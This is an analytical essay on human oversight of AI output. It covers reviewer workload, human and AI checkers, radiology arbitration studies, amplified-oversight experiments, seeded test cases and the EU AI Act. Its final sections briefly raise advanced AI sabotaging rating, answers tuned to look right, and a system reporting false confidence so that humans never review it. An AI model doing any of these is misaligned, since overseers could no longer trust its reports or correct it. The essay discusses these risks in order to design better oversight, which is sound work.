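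## What the findings mean for staffing human oversight of AI

Managers can hold people accountable for checking carefully only if they give them enough time. That time is getting scarce because AI systems are producing much more work to check. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI system, Claude, now writes 90 per cent of the company's code. Each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the company still had the same number of reviewers per engineer, and they did all the reviewing themselves, code that got half an hour of attention in 2024 would now get 40 seconds.

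AI can do some of that reviewing, and much of the extra code may be routine. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that humans remain involved in AI research even though AI is automating some parts of it. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

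### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has to check 10,000 pieces of AI-written work, and 100 of them are bad. Its AI checker catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but also flags 10 per cent of the good ones. A person catches 70 per cent of the bad ones, flags 5 per cent of the good ones, and takes three minutes over each piece, or 500 hours in all.

If the person and the AI checker judge independently and their errors are unrelated, they both miss only six of the 100 bad outputs. They can catch the other 94 if an arbitrator settles every disagreement correctly. But they disagree on 1,424 outputs, of which 1,386 are good. At ten minutes each, arbitration takes 237 hours on top of the 500 hours of reading. They also both flag about 50 good outputs, which the arbitrator never sees because there is no disagreement to settle.

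Only one disagreement in 37 involves a bad output. If the arbitrator got used to false alarms and dismissed half of the 38 real problems, the total number of problems caught would fall from 94 to 75, not much better than one person working alone.

Now suppose people see the AI checker's verdict before they read. They accept all 80 of its correct flags, but they search less carefully where it found nothing and catch only half of the 20 bad outputs it missed, for a total of 90. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 1,070 flagged outputs and three minutes on each of the rest, the work takes about 625 hours. The organisation could also have people look only at the flagged outputs.

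| Arrangement | Bad outputs caught | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything without AI | 70 | 500 |
| People examine only what the AI checker flags | 80 | 178 |
| People see the AI checker's verdicts and read everything | 90 | 625 |
| A person and the AI checker judge independently, with perfect arbitration | 94 | 737 |

The hours for people reading everything without arbitration don't include any time spent sorting out good outputs that only the person flags. Counting that time would narrow the gap between the last two arrangements.

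In this example, a reviewer who examines only the flagged outputs catches more bad ones than a person working alone, in about a third of the time. Reading the other 8,930 outputs takes another 447 hours and finds ten more bad ones, or one for about every 45 hours of work. That may still be worthwhile if a bad output could shut down a hospital's computers.

These totals would be lower if the person and the AI checker tended to miss the same outputs, as in the earlier example of faint cancers. Suppose 25 of the bad outputs are subtle. The AI checker misses 16 of those and four of the rest, while the person misses 20 of the subtle ones and ten of the rest. Their individual catch rates are the same as before, but together they now catch about 87 bad outputs instead of 94, even when the person judges independently. If she missed everything the AI checker missed, the total would be only 80, however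 carefully she read. An organisation should therefore measure how much their misses overlap on a sample before it pays for thousands of second readings.

### What arbitration costs in breast screening

Breast screening gives a more realistic idea of how much arbitration an AI might create. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran a simulation on 275,900 past cases from Britain and Hungary, each originally read by two radiologists. They replaced the second radiologist's opinion with an AI's. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent, or from about 9,000 cases to 34,000, but the total human workload fell by 30.0 to 44.8 per cent. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which made the AI.

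Removing one of two readings would halve the work if nothing else changed, but the extra arbitration used up between a tenth and two-fifths of that saving. The loss depends on how much work each arbitration takes. The lower figure is what one would get if an arbitration took as much work as one reading, and the upper figure if it took as much as four.

Disagreement may have risen partly because the AI worked independently. The original second radiologists could look at the first radiologist's opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

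The simulation can't show how well arbitrators would cope with nearly four times as many cases. When the AI disagreed with two radiologists who had agreed with each other, there was no past arbitration to consult, so the researchers assumed the radiologists' opinion would stand. In the simulation, the AI could therefore never reveal a cancer both radiologists had missed. This may help explain why cancer detection at the British sites fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6 per 1,000 cases. The simulation also assumed that the first radiologist would read just as carefully when paired with an AI.

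In a real clinic, reading scans may be only a small part of the job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated how much time Norway's national screening programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI. In 2024, reading each of 247,000 examinations twice, at a minute per reading, took 6.5 years of radiologists' work. An AI reader would save about half of that. But these readings made up only 9 per cent of radiologists' total work at the breast centres, so their workload would fall by 4.5 per cent.

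A higher recall rate could easily erase even that saving. The radiologists spent another 6.2 years of work examining women they had recalled. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, that work would grow to 10.8 years, an increase larger than the time saved on reading.

More disagreement could also cancel the saving. The researchers allowed five minutes for each consensus discussion, with an average of 2.5 radiologists taking part, so each discussion took 12.5 minutes of work, compared with one minute for a reading. If the share of examinations that needed a discussion rose by nine percentage points, as arbitration did in the simulation, the extra discussions would take about 3.6 years of work and cancel the saving. However, these time allowances are deliberately generous. With the average times the Norwegian centres recorded, about a quarter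 of the saving would remain.

An organisation can reduce arbitration by asking the first reader to look again before involving anyone else. The safety-net alert in German breast screening worked this way, and the share of women whose scans went to a consensus conference hardly rose.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on amplified oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people use limited effort to supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult to check unaided. Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to help people judge AI systems, even ones that outperform human experts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods: dividing cases between people and an AI, and giving people AI help with the cases they received.

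The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI rater that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

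The people were online workers with no special training in fact-checking. The researchers combined human and AI verdicts by having people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
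| AI, with people voting on those sentences after seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. This fits the earlier fact-checking results, in which automating the confident cases also worked best. Automating those cases saves time too. Raters in the first experiment averaged 25 ratings an hour, so five or six ratings of every sentence took about 420 hours. Raters in a later experiment on less certain sentences averaged only 14 an hour, but even at that speed the 280 sentences would take about 110 hours.

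The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Judging from the accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and people never saw about 125 of them, so even perfect human raters could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5 per cent. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

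Jain and colleagues gave different groups different parts of the AI's output to find out what kind of help works best. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
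| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45 per cent follows from the other two figures for that group. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence still had to reach their own conclusion, and they gained when the AI was right without losing when it was wrong. These figures can't show whether people who saw a verdict searched less or searched just as much and then deferred to it.

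The advantage of showing only evidence is promising but not certain. The comparison with unaided raters had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, so one such result could easily arise by chance. They repeated the experiment with more people, which produced the 91.3 per cent figure. However, many of those people may have had practice, because anyone from the earlier experiments could take part. In a later round, practised raters without AI help reached 90.3 per cent with the same division of cases. Practice may therefore explain about half of the apparent gain from showing evidence.

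By that later round, individual raters working without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1. Across groups with and without help, raters averaged 13 ratings an hour, about half the rate in the first experiment. They may therefore have been taking more care as well as getting better. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing whether its AI help still works as its staff improve.

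The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80 per cent of their ratings right, but it made little difference. Without AI help, raters offered the bonus were 68.9 per cent accurate and the others were 67.3 per cent accurate, a gap that could be due to chance. The bonus also didn't stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

### Finding out whether people still check

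In the worked example, the AI checker misses 20 bad outputs. A reader who searches as well as she would alone catches 14 of them, while one whose effort has dropped catches 10. A manager couldn't tell these readers apart, because chance could easily produce that gap and nobody would know how many errors both the reader and the AI had missed.

The manager could use seeded test cases to tell a careful reader from a careless one. Suppose the manager adds 100 bad outputs that the AI checker has passed. The careful reader should catch about 70 of them and the careless one about 50, a difference too large to be due to chance. The extra reading takes only five hours.

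The seeded cases would also make errors less rare. Among the outputs that the AI checker passes, about one in 450 is bad without the seeded cases and one in 75 with them. Since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, this alone might help them stay alert. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Bonuses like those Yin and colleagues propose could strengthen the effect, though the researchers warn that adding real cases the AI gets wrong may change the mix of cases. Seeded cases also test only for errors that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who catches every familiar mistake could still miss a new kind.

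Seeded cases could be especially useful for supervising AI agents that ask permission before actions such as deleting a file. The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. If five of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100 per cent. A few fake harmful requests, which the software would block even if approved, would quickly distinguish the two.

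Sending people fewer requests would also help. If software could safely approve 900 harmless requests out of every 1,000, one in 20 of the remaining requests would be harmful instead of one in 200, and the person would have ten times as long to consider each.

All these calculations assume that people check equally well for hundreds of hours, which is unlikely. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth warns that people may get exhausted if they have too much to verify, or lose their vigilance if they have too little to do. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12 per cent more mental fatigue. He suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and keeping part of the working day free from oversight. Both ideas are sensible, but organisations would need more staff to adopt them.

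### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them.

Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This is unfair about skills, because another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But he has a point about attention. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or limits how many cases she may handle, so she could have full authority to overrule an AI but only 20 seconds to decide whether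 to do so.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The second person adds more protection when she judges more independently. Suppose that each person working alone would wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of false matches get past both. But if the second person knew her colleague's answer and went along with half of the mistakes, 5 per cent would get through. The rule will therefore work best if neither person learns the other's answer before giving her own.

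The Act also does not settle how much oversight routine cases need. Based on European screening guidelines and their own understanding of the Act, Hovda and colleagues believe that AI can currently reduce workload most by replacing one of two radiologists. But they point out that the term "oversight" in the Act still needs defining, and that a definition might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

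### Work that the reviewer may not understand

Most of the experiments on effort used images or short tasks, where a person can often settle a disagreement by looking again. A radiologist can examine the area an AI has marked, and a biopsy may later show whether she was right. Someone supervising AI research may instead have to judge a long proof or complicated program that she could not have written herself.

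Some of the findings probably still apply. However difficult the work is, people have less reason to search for errors if the AI is nearly always right, and they may stop searching too early if they see its verdict first. Shared errors could be a bigger problem than in radiology, because an AI checker may have learned from much the same data as the AI it checks.

The benefits of showing disagreement seem less likely to carry over. A reviewer who can't follow either side of an argument might work harder and still guess, or choose the explanation that sounds more convincing. Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters two AI-written explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were right 64.9 per cent of the time on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters without help, a gap that could be due to chance. A better version of this setup might help more,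 because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and the raters had a lot of text to read.

Arbitration would also take far longer. If settling each of the 1,424 disagreements in the worked example took two days instead of ten minutes, one person would need about 13 years. Some disagreements about scientific work can be settled only in a laboratory, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping as much with laboratory work.

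Seeded test cases need known answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to get as AI improves. Researchers could insert an error into work they know is correct, such as a computer-checked proof. But finding one wrong step in an otherwise sound proof is different from noticing that a whole research plan depends on a bad assumption.

An X-ray looks the same whoever reads it, but developers who train an AI on people's approval may reward answers that merely look right to those people. Jain and colleagues also warn that more advanced AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process, which is one of their reasons for keeping people involved even if AI raters become more accurate than people. Experiments with accidental errors can't show how many deliberate ones a reviewer would catch.

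Giving people only the cases on which an AI is uncertain is risky, because a system that was hiding something could report high confidence. An organisation could also have people check a random sample of the work that its AI checker has passed. In the worked example, 500 of those outputs would take 25 hours to read and about one would be bad, so a sample of that size could reveal a widespread problem but would probably miss a rare one.
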